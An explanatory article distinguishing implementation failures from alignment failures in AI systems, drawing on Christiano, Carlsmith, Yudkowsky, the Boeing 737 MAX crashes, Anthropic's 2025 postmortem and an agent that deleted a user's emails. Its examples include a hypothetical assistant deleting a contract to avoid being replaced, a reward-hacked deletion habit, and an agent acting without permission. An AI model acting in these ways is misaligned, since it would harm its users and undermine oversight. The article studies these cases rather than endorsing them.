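# Implementation failure and alignment failure in AI systems: bugs, robustness and behaviour outside the training distribution

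## From what a person wants to what a system does: where things go wrong

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can fail the person it works for in two broad ways. In an implementation failure, the aim is sound, but the system falls short of it because it is badly built, not skilled enough or unreliable. In an alignment failure, also called misalignment, the system is trying to do something the person does not want. Writers usually separate the two because they need different remedies and respond differently to progress. Making a system more capable reduces its blunders, but it also makes a system with an unwanted aim better at achieving that aim. Writers also call implementation failures technical failures, malfunctions, capability failures, incompetence or mistakes, and some researchers use "misalignment" for any behaviour the person did not want, whatever its cause.

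### The chain from wish to behaviour

The chain begins with a principal, the person or organisation whose goals the system should serve. Someone has to turn what the principal wants into a specification, which may be a typed instruction, a set of rules, a collection of examples or a formula that scores results. Specifications leave out some of what the principal wants. For example, a person who asks an assistant to tidy a mailbox also wants to keep the tax records, but wouldn't think to mention it.

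In conventional software, a programmer turns the specification into code. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are trained instead. A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts with an enormous quantity of text. The model receives a passage and assigns a probability to each word or word fragment that might come next. An algorithm compares those probabilities with the actual continuation and adjusts the weights slightly to make that continuation more likely. After enough repetitions, the model can continue almost any text plausibly, but this does not yet make it useful.

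Developers therefore train it further. They give it examples of good answers to imitate, and they use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a person, another model or an automatic test, and the score is called the reward. The algorithm uses only this score, which is a proxy for what the developer wants. If two ways of doing a task earn the same score, the reward does not favour the one the developer intended.

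Training produces both whatever the model has learned to pursue and its competence, meaning the knowledge and skill it uses in that pursuit. "Trying" and "believing" are shorthand when applied to a model. We say a model believes that two files are identical if it goes on to act as though they were. The last link is the setting in which people use the system. Training examples come from a range of situations, called the training distribution, and real use can bring situations outside it.

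A model on its own only produces text. To make it an agent, a system that carries out a job over many steps, developers wrap it in an ordinary program. The program gives the model the user's instruction and a list of tools, such as "search mail" or "move message". The model outputs a line of text naming a tool and its inputs. The program runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the cycle repeats until the model outputs a message that the job is finished. Because the model can process only a limited amount of text at once, the program shortens or discards the older parts on long jobs. An agent is thus partly a trained model and partly hand-written code, and "the system" can mean either the model or the whole assembly, an ambiguity that matters only when something breaks.

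### A deleted contract

Suppose Anna, who runs a small building firm, tells a mail assistant to archive every message more than six months old and to delete nothing except spam and exact duplicates. The assistant works through four thousand messages overnight. A week later, Anna looks for the signed contract with a new software supplier and finds that the message and its attachment no longer exist. Any of six things could have caused this.

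1. The archive tool has a bug. It copies a message to the archive and then erases the original, and the programmer forgot to make it check that the copy had succeeded. The contract was too large to copy. The model had asked for exactly the right operation.
2. The job ran long, and the surrounding program shortened the earlier text to make room. In the shortened version Anna's instruction became "clear out messages older than six months". The word "archive" had gone and so had the ban on deleting. The model cleared them out.
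3. The mailbox held two messages from the supplier with the same subject line and the same file name. The model concluded that they were duplicates and deleted one. The survivor turned out to be the unsigned draft.
4. The supplier's mail program had packed the contract into a file called winmail.dat, a wrapper that many mail readers cannot open. The model had met hardly any such messages in training. It saw an empty message with an unreadable attachment and classed it as spam.
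5. During training the developer had scored practice runs by how few old messages remained at the end. Deleting a message scored as well as archiving it and took fewer steps. The model acquired a habit of deleting, which Anna's wording did not overcome.
6. The contract commits the firm to a rival product that will replace the assistant. The model read it, understood what Anna would want done with it, and deleted it in order to stay in use.

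Anna has lost the same document in all six cases, but two of them are easier to classify than the others. By any definition, the archive bug is an implementation failure, since the model attempted the right thing and the code failed, and the attempt to avoid replacement is an alignment failure.

In the case of the shortened instruction, the model followed the text it received, which looks like good faith. But the system as a whole received a clear order from Anna and did something else. Whether the assistant was trying to do what Anna wanted depends on whether "the assistant" means the model or the whole system.

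The mistaken duplicate may be more than simple incompetence, because the model could have opened both files and compared them. If it skipped the check because graders in training had seldom looked for one, then its false belief came partly from what training had taught it to pursue. The unreadable attachment is also hard to classify. A more skilled model would have recognised the format, and a more cautious one would have left alone a message it could not read. It is not obvious whether such caution belongs with skill or with motive.

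The failure caused by the badly written reward can be classified as an implementation failure by its cause, or as an alignment failure by the state of the model it left behind. By the night of the deletion, the model was quite skilfully pursuing something Anna did not want, but this began with poor scoring code. The same habit could have come from an ordinary bug if the developer had designed a sensible score and then mistyped a line of it.

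### Errors of functioning and errors of conclusion

Alan Turing (1950) distinguished two kinds of machine error in reply to the claim that machines cannot make mistakes, which he thought confused the two. "Errors of functioning" come from a mechanical or electrical fault that makes the machine behave differently than its designers intended. Philosophers, he observed, like to ignore these and discuss "abstract machines", mathematical fictions that by definition never break down and in that sense never make mistakes. "Errors of conclusion" arise only when someone attaches a meaning to the output. A machine that types a false equation makes one even if all its parts are working. So does a machine that reaches a false conclusion by scientific induction, a method that Turing wrote we must expect to give wrong results occasionally. The model that mistook a draft for a duplicate is a good example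 of this last kind of error.

This distinction is an ancestor of the modern one, but neither sort of error concerns the machine's goal. Software bugs also fit it badly, because a computer can run a faulty program with no electrical fault and still not do what its programmer meant. A few lines earlier, though, Turing described a machine programmed to win the imitation game, which would deliberately get some sums wrong because perfect arithmetic would give it away. He suggested that a mechanical fault in such a machine would probably show up as an unsuitable choice of which mistake to make. So a wrong sum can mean that the machine is working as intended, and the sum alone isn't enough to tell whether it is.

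### The right product and the product built right

Software engineers routinely check whether a product serves its purpose. GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* credits the engineer Barry Boehm, writing in 1984, with the usual distinction between verification and validation. Engineers verify a product by asking "am I building the product right?" and validate it by asking "am I building the right product?"

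Boehm's formal definition of validation is weaker than the slogan. According to UC Irvine's lecture slides *Requirements Verification and Validation* (2010), he defines verification as determining whether the products of one development phase fulfil the requirements set in the previous phase, and validation as evaluating whether the finished software complies with the software requirements. Taken literally, both compare the product with something already written down, so an error in the requirements themselves could go undetected. Other definitions cover such errors. In their software-testing textbook, Pezzè and Young include in validation a search for discrepancies between people's actual needs and the analysts' specification. The National Academies similarly tie verification to what was specified and validation to the system's operational goals.

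A sample requirement in the UC Irvine slides shows how a system can pass one of the two checks and fail the other. The requirement is that a train's doors shall open when the train is stopped, and the test is whether they open once ground speed equals zero. A controller would pass this test even if it opened the doors while the train waited at a red signal in a tunnel. A companion test requires the doors to lock at one mile per hour and above, so neither test covers a train moving at half a mile per hour.

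Anna's assistant with the badly written reward has the same problem as the tunnel train: it performs well by its score, but the score is wrong. An engineer can read the door controller's code and compare it with the requirement, but a trained model has only billions of weights to inspect. Developers therefore rely heavily on testing its behaviour, and they can be confident in the results only about as far as the tests resemble the conditions of real use.

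### Technical and philosophical failure

In a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, applied a version of the distinction to machines more intelligent than people. He defined philosophical failure as trying to build the wrong thing, so that even success would benefit nobody. He defined technical failure as building an AI that does not work as its builder thinks it should, because the builder has misunderstood the code. He called these "informal fuzzy categories" that are not mutually exclusive, and thought the border between them thin because people often need technical understanding to work out what they want.

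His example of philosophical failure is a programmer who builds an AI to implement a favoured political system, such as communism or libertarianism, in the expectation that it will make people happier. That prediction may be false. But the programmer has made the political system the AI's fixed goal instead of a means to happiness, so the AI cannot abandon it when evidence shows the prediction was wrong.

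Yudkowsky illustrated technical failure with a story about the US Army. Researchers trained a neural network on fifty photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and fifty of trees alone. The network also correctly classified another hundred photographs that they had kept out of training. The Pentagon then ran its own tests and found that the network did no better than chance. The tanks had been photographed on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather instead of tanks. Testing on the held-out photographs could not reveal this because they had the same link between tanks and cloudy weather.

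The story is poorly sourced. Yudkowsky said in a footnote that it might be apocryphal and that he could find no first-hand report. The writer Gwern Branwen later collected dozens of tellings in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* and found no primary source either. The versions contradict one another. In some, the tanks appear in sunshine and the empty woods under cloud. In others, the clue is the angle of the shadows, how the film was developed, or the difference between glamorous pictures of friendly tanks and blurred spy photographs of enemy ones. Branwen traces the legend to a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin probably asked at a conference in the 1960s, about a real project to find tanks in aerial photographs. Laveen Kanal, who worked on the project, recalled that it went well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. The team's preliminary studies also describe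 removing absolute brightness from the images, so it is doubtful that their method could have sorted pictures by weather. Branwen accepts that such errors occur, but thinks the tale exaggerates them and advises people to use real examples.

Yudkowsky's argument does not depend on the tank story. He was criticising a proposal, published in 2001 by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, to train simple machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then build the result into more intelligent machines as their innate values. Yudkowsky objected that many different rules fit the same training examples. A network that separates smiling faces from frowning ones might also respond to a tiny drawing of a smiley face. While the machine is weak, it can trigger that response only by making people smile, so its makers see the behaviour they wanted. A vastly more powerful machine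 could trigger it by covering the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. The code would run as written in both cases. Such a system, he wrote, will "appear to work within a fixed context, then fail when the context changes".

Hibbard rejected the diagnosis in *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), arguing that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework that separates an AI's motives from its means, with one particular algorithm, the feed-forward neural network. By then he also favoured a two-layer design, which Yudkowsky's chapter summarises. In this design, people's expressions of agreement train the machine to recognise happiness, and recognised happiness reinforces its choice of actions. This meets part of the objection, because people can keep correcting the recogniser after the machine is deployed. It helps less if the machine becomes able to manufacture the agreement. Yudkowsky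 raised a similar worry about code that maximises its programmers' satisfaction with it, since a superintelligence might achieve that goal by rewriting the programmers' brains.

Technical failure in the 2008 sense therefore mostly means trusting a system outside the conditions in which it was tested, and crashes and mistyped lines of code barely figure in it. The term also doesn't mean the same thing as implementation failure. Yudkowsky classed the smiley-face machine as a technical failure, but the machine is extremely competent and is trying to do something nobody wants, so it is misaligned on the narrow definition. Similarly, Anna's assistant has a habit of deleting because its developer misjudged what the score would produce. That is a technical failure in Yudkowsky's vocabulary and an alignment failure in much of the later research.

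## Alignment as motive and alignment as result

Alignment has narrow and broad definitions. Under the narrow ones, a system is aligned if it is trying to do what its principal wants, or at least if nothing is wrong with its objectives. Such a system can still have an implementation failure. Under the broad ones, a system is aligned if it actually does what its principal wants, so an implementation failure is a kind of misalignment.

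### Trying to do what someone wants

The best-known narrow definition comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*. An AI, A, is aligned with an operator, H, if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". Christiano's model is a human assistant who is trying their hardest to help. He listed four kinds of error that such an assistant can make while remaining aligned:

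- They may misunderstand an instruction, or be wrong about what H wants at a particular moment.
- They may know too little about the world to foresee that an action has a bad side effect.
- They may know too little about H's preferences to realise that H would object to a side effect.
- They may set out to build an aligned AI of their own and end up with an unaligned one.

As the last item shows, a system that is aligned under this definition could still cause a disaster by designing its successor badly. Extra knowledge or skill would make the assistant better at its job but not more aligned in Christiano's sense, because he uses the word only for motives.

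The phrase "trying to do what H wants" has two readings, which Christiano distinguished using terms from philosophy. Suppose A thinks that H likes apples and goes to the shop to buy some, but H really prefers oranges. On the *de dicto* reading ("of what is said"), A is trying to do what H wants, because A aims to do whatever H wants and has a false belief about what that is. On the *de re* reading ("of the thing"), A is not, because A is trying to buy apples and H doesn't want apples. Christiano intended the *de dicto* reading, so he counts A as aligned.

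A system can also be aligned on the de re reading but not on the de dicto one. A machine built to buy oranges, with no notion of H, is trying to do something that H does in fact want, but not because H wants it. It gets better results than the apple-buyer, at least until H stops wanting oranges. The machine then has no reason to find out what H would like instead, whereas the apple-buyer does.

An assistant that wants to get H's wishes right must sometimes ask about them. Christiano expects an aligned AI to weigh how much the choice matters to H, how confident it is in its guess and how annoying the question would be. An aligned AI can still misjudge this and fail to ask when it should. So the fact that Anna's mail assistant deleted the signed contract as a duplicate without opening both files does not prove that it was misaligned. It may have misjudged how much care Anna would want. But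 if training had left it indifferent to what Anna would want, it was misaligned even on the narrow definition.

Christiano admitted that his definition was "extremely imprecise". He thought it a mistake to assume that a trained system is trying to achieve the objective its developers optimised it for. Evolution optimised human beings for reproductive fitness, yet it would be wrong to describe people as motivated to maximise it. He considered "what H wants" even more problematic, and counted clarifying it as part of the alignment problem. If an assistant is too limited to recognise or communicate with H, it may also be meaningless to ask whether the two are aligned. He hoped that researchers would find a more precise concept, but perhaps only after they had made significant progress.

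He also accepted that a broader definition, or the de re reading, would be defensible. He liked them less because they include many problems that he thought were less urgent and likely to need quite different techniques. In the discussion that followed, he withdrew that remark because he thought nobody should use a definition to rank research priorities, but he still wanted a term for the narrower problem. It is now usually called "intent alignment".

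### Problems with objectives

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines misaligned behaviour as behaviour that the designers did not intend and that arises specifically from problems with the system's objectives. His example is an AI built to make money on the stock market that loses money because it was wrong about whether a share price would rise or fall. The designer did not intend the loss, but the AI's behaviour was not misaligned, because it was trying to make money and failed through a lack of competence.

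Carlsmith thinks that misaligned behaviour typically looks competent. He compares it to a heat-seeking missile pursuing the wrong target rather than a nuclear plant melting down, and to an employee stealing from the company rather than giving a bad presentation. But in another of his examples, an AI runs an electrical grid that should supply two towns, and problems with its objectives lead it, in certain storms, to send electricity only to the first. This is misaligned behaviour by his definition, though to residents of the second town it would look much like any other power cut.

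Carlsmith chose "unintended" over "unwanted" because a developer might wish that a game-playing system played even better, and every such shortfall would then count as unwanted. But designers don't have intentions about every situation. If an asteroid lands near a robot, there may be no fact about how its designers intended it to react, and Carlsmith allows that "would be unwanted" may work better in such cases.

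Carlsmith's definition and Christiano's usually treat mistakes the same way, but they can differ on systems that make none. Carlsmith imagines Bob, who wants as many paperclips as possible and builds Fred, who wants the same. By Carlsmith's definition, Fred is fully aligned with Bob as long as he keeps trying to maximise paperclips, even if his attempts destroy paperclips or kill Bob. Fred doesn't need any view about what Bob wants. On Christiano's de dicto reading, Fred would have to be trying to do what Bob wants, and sharing Bob's goal would not be enough. Carlsmith notes that people sometimes overlook this difference.

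In Carlsmith's terms, a "fully" aligned system never behaves in a misaligned way on any input that the laws of physics allow, while a "practically" aligned system never does so on any input it will actually receive. He uses "inputs" to mean information that arrives through the channels the designers intended, such as the text someone types to a language model. He excludes direct interference with the system's internals, such as changing its weights, because a soldier can count as loyal even if brain surgery could make him disloyal. A fault that scrambled a model's weights in storage would seem to fall outside the test for the same reason, whatever the model did afterwards.

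Christiano raised a problem with the stock-market example in response to Carlsmith. Suppose the AI believes that a share will rise when it is about to fall. Given that false belief, we would rather the AI were trying to lose money, because it would then bet against the share and make a profit. In this sense, the AI is trying to do something we don't want. To call it aligned anyway, we have to judge its objectives together with the abilities we had in mind for it. Carlsmith accepts this and says he has no rigorous way of attributing behaviour to objectives as opposed to other causes. He doubts that the line will always be deep or easy to draw, but still finds it useful. If necessary, he writes, we could stop talking about alignment and discuss unintended or catastrophic behaviour directly.

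The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses a definition of this kind, calling a model misaligned when it acquires goals that conflict with its developers' intentions. Christiano's definition refers to the operator instead of the developer, and the two may want different things. If a developer trained Anna's assistant to fill her storage quota so that she would buy more, the assistant could be aligned with the developer while working against Anna.

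### Doing what someone wants

OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) introduced InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 trained further on human judgements of its answers. The paper describes alignment as training models to act as the user intends, which it spells out as being helpful, honest and harmless. Honesty includes not fabricating information, so a model that invents a court case has failed at alignment, whether it was trying to mislead the user or had simply produced a plausible continuation.

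In *Position*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) distinguish three ideals behind the word "alignment" by what people want to align and with what. They use InstructGPT to illustrate one of them.

**Task reliability** is the ideal behind the InstructGPT usage. An AI is aligned if it does what we want it to do, and misaligned insofar as its outputs fall short, in any respect, of the most competent outputs possible. Here, alignment means bringing measurable behaviour into line with the developer's intentions. A vision model becomes more aligned when it describes pictures more accurately, and a chatbot when it makes up fewer facts. Every shortfall is misalignment by definition, including implementation failures, so the standard is extremely demanding and no existing system fully meets it.

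Under **social judiciousness**, a system is misaligned if its outputs, in the setting where people use it, create, perpetuate or worsen undesirable trends in society, whatever the cause. A recommendation system built to maximise clicks can do exactly that and still be misaligned in this sense if it makes people addicted or divides them. Incompetence can cause the same sort of harm, as when a policing tool learns biased associations from its training data.

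**Takeover avoidance** comes from research on future systems far more capable than people. Under this ideal, a model is misaligned if it optimises for undesirable effects in the real world. Accidents and random errors are not optimised for, so an ordinary bug does not count as misalignment. This ideal is the closest of the three to the narrow family, though it does not mention what the model is trying to do or what anybody wants.

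Jha and colleagues also argue that work towards one ideal can set back another. They note that the phrase "AI alignment" first appeared around 2016 in research on AI takeover and gained its other meanings as more academics and companies began using it. The task-reliability sense came later, though it may be closer to what the word suggests to an ordinary reader.

Some writers use both families of definition at once. *AI Alignment*, a survey by Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), notes that no definition of alignment is universally accepted. Their own definition starts from behaviour, with the aim of making AI systems "behave in line with human intentions and values", but they add that alignment focuses more on a system's objectives than on its capabilities. They later apply "misalignment" to undesirable or harmful behaviours that do not comply with human intentions. In a footnote, they give the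 fairly harmless example of an agent that fails to clean a room the way its owner wants, but they do not give the cause, which could be a bad motor.

The survey also makes robustness one of four aims of alignment, alongside interpretability, controllability and ethicality. A robust system copes with varied situations, including rare and extreme events, and with people who deliberately try to make it misbehave. The survey says the system's objective should stay correct under these conditions "in addition to capabilities". A system whose skills break down in an unfamiliar situation therefore fails to meet one of the aims of alignment, even though the survey focuses mainly on objectives. However, the survey treats the four aims as intermediate steps towards matching human intentions.

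An undated forum comment, *Is every undesired behavior an AI system exhibits "misalignment", regardless of the cause?*, makes this point with an invented incident. A navigation app sends drivers around accidents and has a check to stop it from overfilling the alternative route. Seven collisions happen within half an hour on an icy road from a ski resort, and the alternative is a county road that can take 400 vehicles an hour. The app applies that limit separately to each collision, so it allows 2,800 vehicles an hour. The county road has no mobile reception, so the app cannot detect the jam, and it diverts 5,000 vehicles there over two hours. Hundreds of people spend the night stranded in the snow.

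If the app's objective is to get drivers home quickly without overfilling any road, its failure is an arithmetic error, and it is clearly misaligned on the task-reliability definition but not on the narrow ones. However, the error is in the part of the program that expresses the aim of not overfilling roads. Someone could equally well say that the app has the wrong objective, which is to keep the traffic from each collision under 400 vehicles an hour. Carlsmith's worry about attributing behaviour to objectives therefore applies even to a few lines of ordinary code.

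### Two ways of dividing the work

In reply to Christiano's essay, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah compared two ways of splitting up the problem of building AI that does what we want. The first splits it into *definition* and *optimisation*. Researchers define the behaviour they want, for instance as a mathematical function that scores every outcome, and then work out how to obtain that behaviour. The second, taken from the essay, splits it into *motivation* and *competence*. Researchers build a system that is trying to do what we want, and then make it competent enough to succeed.

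Both divisions cover the whole problem, but they put the boundary in different places. The table applies them to the six ways Anna's assistant might have lost her contract.

| What went wrong | Definition or optimisation | Motivation or competence |
|---|---|---|
| The archive tool erased a message it had failed to copy | Optimisation | Competence of the whole assembly; the model made no mistake |
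| The program shortened Anna's instruction | Optimisation | Competence of the whole assembly |
| The model mistook the signed contract for a duplicate | Optimisation, unless the training score ignored such losses | Competence, unless the model was indifferent to the loss |
| The model took an unreadable attachment for spam | Optimisation | Competence |
| Training had rewarded an empty mailbox | Definition | Motivation |
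| The model deleted the contract to stay in use | Optimisation, unless the training score favoured staying in use | Motivation |

Under the first division, a forgotten line of code and a deliberate betrayal can both be failures of optimisation, because in either case the developer may have defined the right behaviour but not obtained it. Under the second, the betrayal belongs with the badly chosen score, because in both cases the model pursues something Anna doesn't want. The misunderstanding about duplicates is normally a failure of competence, like the first error on Christiano's list.

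Shah preferred dividing the problem into motivation and competence, partly because he thought this isolates the urgent part. A system that is trying to help will make mistakes but is much less likely to cause human extinction. People also give us working examples of good motivation, whereas nobody can write down the best possible behaviour for a given goal, let alone carry it out. Shah also expected small errors to matter less. A slightly wrong definition can have terrible results under heavy optimisation, because the system exploits whatever the definition leaves out, but a small lack of skill probably leads to small problems. Finally, this division leaves room for conversation between the system and the person, which is awkward to include if someone has to settle the definition in advance.

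He conceded, however, that the scheme was informal, while definition and optimisation can draw on the established mathematics of expected utility, in which an agent picks the action with the best average score. Little research had used the newer scheme, so nobody could be sure it would prove useful. He also expected many researchers to answer that any sufficiently intelligent system will behave like a maximiser of some score, which would bring back the old problems. Other participants disputed the claim about urgency. Wei Dai thought some competence problems were urgent too, and Vanessa Kosoy thought a well-meaning agent could still make catastrophic mistakes. Evan Hubinger has since used the term "capability robustness" for competence that persists in unfamiliar situations.

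### The Boeing 737 MAX

A July 2026 post on the forum LessWrong proposed MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System of the Boeing 737 MAX airliner, as a real case of an aligned system that killed people. More than 300 people died in two crashes. The NTSB's *Investigation of Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302* records that the Lion Air flight crashed in the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, shortly after taking off from Jakarta. Five months later, a similar malfunction brought down the Ethiopian Airlines flight and killed all 157 people on board, according to HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*.

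The post argues that MCAS was aligned by Christiano's definition, because it was trying to do what its designers intended even though it was wrong about the state of the aircraft. Boeing wanted MCAS to lower the aircraft's nose when it rose too high. Faulty sensor data indicated that the nose was too high, so MCAS lowered it. The post concludes that a safe system needs more than alignment. It adds that the designers were not exactly to blame either, because MCAS had encountered a particularly unlikely situation.

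The official investigation by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, supports most of the story but not that last remark. According to its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the 737 MAX had larger engines than its predecessors, which affected its handling when the nose was at a steep angle to the oncoming air. Boeing added MCAS partly so that the aircraft would feel like earlier models and pilots would need no new simulator training. The aircraft had a sensor on each side to measure the angle of the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time, and on the Lion Air flight it used the left one. An engineer had fitted that sensor the day before the crash, after a repair company had most likely miscalibrated it, and it read about 21 degrees higher than the right one.

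Once the pilots had retracted the flaps, MCAS began to tilt the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The pilots could counter this with an electric switch, but using it also reset MCAS, which could act again five seconds later. The captain countered MCAS for a while, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small. The force needed to hold the nose up rose above 100 pounds, exceeding the regulatory limit of 75, and the aircraft dived.

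KNKT found that MCAS "was not a fail-safe design and did not include redundancy", so one bad sensor could set it off. Boeing had rated an unwanted activation as "major", a grade below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", so it did not have to do the deeper analysis that could have exposed the weakness. In giving that rating, Boeing assumed that pilots would respond correctly within about three seconds. On the aircraft's previous flight, with the same faulty sensor, the crew needed 3 minutes and 40 seconds and went through twelve activations before they switched off the electric trim and flew on safely. During development, Boeing's engineers had also raised the limit on each stabiliser movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but they never tested an unwanted activation at the higher limit in the simulator.

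The situation was also not quite as improbable as the post suggests. Boeing knew of 25 false or unexplained stall warnings during or soon after take-off in its 737 fleet over 17 years and 240 million flight hours, most of them due to failures of this type of sensor. That is rare, but KNKT concluded that Boeing should have foreseen and assessed such failures.

The investigators also found an ordinary software fault. The certified design included a message to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed. A subcontractor's software showed the message only on aircraft with an optional display, which Lion Air had not chosen, so the message never appeared. KNKT calls this an "implementation error". In the engineers' terms, the message should have failed verification, because the software did not match the certified design. MCAS itself met all the certification requirements, but those requirements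 allowed a design that was not fit for its purpose. This was a validation problem, as with the train doors that open in a tunnel.

The post anticipates several objections. One is that MCAS is not AI, and the author replies that engineers could have built the same function with a neural network. Another is that the system in question should be the whole aircraft. The author agrees that the aircraft, including its sensors, did not do what its designers intended and so was not aligned, but maintains that MCAS on its own was aligned. The same ambiguity arose with Anna's shortened instruction.

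A third objection is that MCAS was not aligned, because its designers would ideally have wanted it to ignore bad data. The investigation gives this some support, since a second sensor was available and the design did not use it for comparison. The author answers that the objection replaces "genuinely trying to do what people want" with "actually doing what people want", which is closer to what people in the field call safety. One commenter made the same distinction, between being aligned in intention and being competent enough to be aligned in consequences, and compared MCAS to a well-meaning city council that lacks the competence to solve a housing shortage. Another found the conclusion unsurprising, because a car can also be an aligned system that kills people if "aligned" is used this way.

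It is doubtful, though, that the narrow definitions apply to MCAS at all. Christiano's definition requires a system to be trying to do what someone wants, and nothing in MCAS represented what Boeing, the pilots or anyone else wanted. It resembles the orange-buying machine more than the human assistant. Carlsmith says it is tempting to speak loosely of a microwave as "trying" to warm food, and he denies that a thermostat plans in pursuit of an objective. If we speak loosely of MCAS as having an objective, his definition gives two answers, depending on what that objective was. If it was to keep the nose from rising too far, MCAS acted on a false reading and was not misaligned. If it was to lower the nose whenever one sensor gave a high reading, MCAS achieved it competently, and the fault was in the objective.

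The broad definitions are easier to apply here. If alignment means task reliability, MCAS was misaligned, whether the cause was the sensor, the code or the requirements. Ji and colleagues would presumably class the failure as a lack of robustness. Social judiciousness fits less well, because two crashes are not a trend in society, but it also concerns how people use a system. That makes the pilots relevant, since Boeing had not told them about MCAS in their manuals or training. Under the takeover-avoidance definition, MCAS was probably not misaligned, because a fixed rule that moves a stabiliser hardly optimises for anything.

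## Bugs: errors in code, data and configuration

A bug is a difference between a system as built and its design. The Boeing 737 MAX had a bug because its certified design included a sensor warning that the software showed only on some aircraft. Letting MCAS act on a single sensor was a worse mistake but not a bug, because the software did what the design required.

The definition needs a design to compare the system with, and often there isn't a complete one. Petricek (2015), in *Miscomputation in Software Development*, points out that calling something a malfunction relies on a specification outside the program's code, and that large software systems rarely have a full one. Common sense fills some of the gaps. For example, nobody has to write down that a mail program shouldn't erase a message it has failed to copy. The definition is harder to apply to trained models because nobody designs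 their weights. But developers plan the data, scoring code and settings that produce the weights, and a departure from that plan is the nearest thing to a bug in the model itself.

Some philosophers doubt that software can malfunction in the way other artefacts do. Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2015) separate dysfunction, where an artefact fails to do what it should, from misfunction, where it may do its job but at least occasionally has unwanted effects as well. They argue that software, considered as a type, can misfunction in a limited sense but cannot dysfunction. A kettle can leave the factory with a broken element that isn't part of its design, whereas a fault in a program is usually in every copy. A related claim is that every software failure not caused by hardware is a design error. *Can't Software Malfunction?* (de Haas and Houkes, 2025) argues that this claim presupposes, among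 other things, what it calls "complete control". The developers of a language model have nothing like that control over its weights, whether or not programmers have it over ordinary code.

To judge whether a bug is relevant to alignment, it helps to ask what it damaged and whether fixing it undoes the damage. Fixing a bug in the software that runs a trained model restores the earlier behaviour immediately, but correcting the training code does not change a model that has already learned the wrong thing.

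### Faults in the machinery that runs a model

In August and early September 2025, users of Claude complained that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the decline to three overlapping faults in the company's servers.

The first was a routing error. From 5 August, 0.8% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for a forthcoming version that could take in a million tokens (words or word fragments) at once. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased the number of misrouted requests, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's programming agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Some were affected much more than others because follow-up messages tended to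 go to the same server as the first. The error was much rarer for customers who used Claude through other companies, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

The second fault was a wrong setting, which Anthropic deployed on 25 August to servers using Google's TPU chips. Claude picks each token at random from the more likely candidates, and the wrong setting occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should almost never have appeared. An answer to an English question might have a Thai greeting in the middle, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. The fault affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 for about three days and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. Anthropic gives no percentage for this fault or the next one, though it says that only a small subset of users might have seen stray Thai.

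The third fault dates back to December 2024, when engineers noticed that the TPU version of Claude occasionally dropped the most probable token from consideration. Some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so they could rank different tokens as the most probable. The engineers added a workaround, then removed it in late August 2025 when they rewrote the code to fix the cause. They didn't know that the workaround had also been hiding a different bug. A fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Whether it failed could also depend on which operations ran before it or whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed that this affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected that it had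 also affected Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

None of the three faults changed the models' weights, and there is no reason to think that Claude pursued different goals in August than in July. They are implementation failures under any narrow definition of alignment. The task-reliability ideal that Jha and colleagues describe implies, oddly, that Claude became less aligned on 5 August and more aligned again when engineers corrected the routing.

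Anthropic was slow to find the faults. Its evaluations missed the decline users were reporting, partly, the company says, because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading conversations that users hadn't sent in as feedback, and each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms. Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better separate working implementations from broken ones, and it plans to run quality checks continuously on the systems its customers use.

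### Losing an instruction

Something close to the second version of Anna's story happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. She had connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to her email. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her instruction, which was to suggest what to archive or delete and "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which replaces earlier text with a summary. Yue wrote that the agent lost her original instruction during compaction. It then started deleting emails. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer hosting it and killed the processes.

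Reports differ on how much she lost. Windows Central reported hundreds of emails, Gizmodo's *Meta Exec Learns the Hard Way* reported the entire inbox, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes an attempt to delete emails. Ahmed (2026) reported in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* that speakers debated the incident on the main stage of the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona.

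Compaction may not be the whole explanation. Yue's commands to stop were new messages, so an earlier summary could not have removed them, though it is unclear whether they reached the model while it was working. Gizmodo also reports that the agent later said it remembered the order and had violated it. This is weak evidence of deliberate disobedience, because a language model's account of its earlier actions is newly generated text, and a model will readily apologise when a user angrily complains that it broke a rule. Yue wasn't sure of the cause. She had removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but she wrote that she might have missed one.

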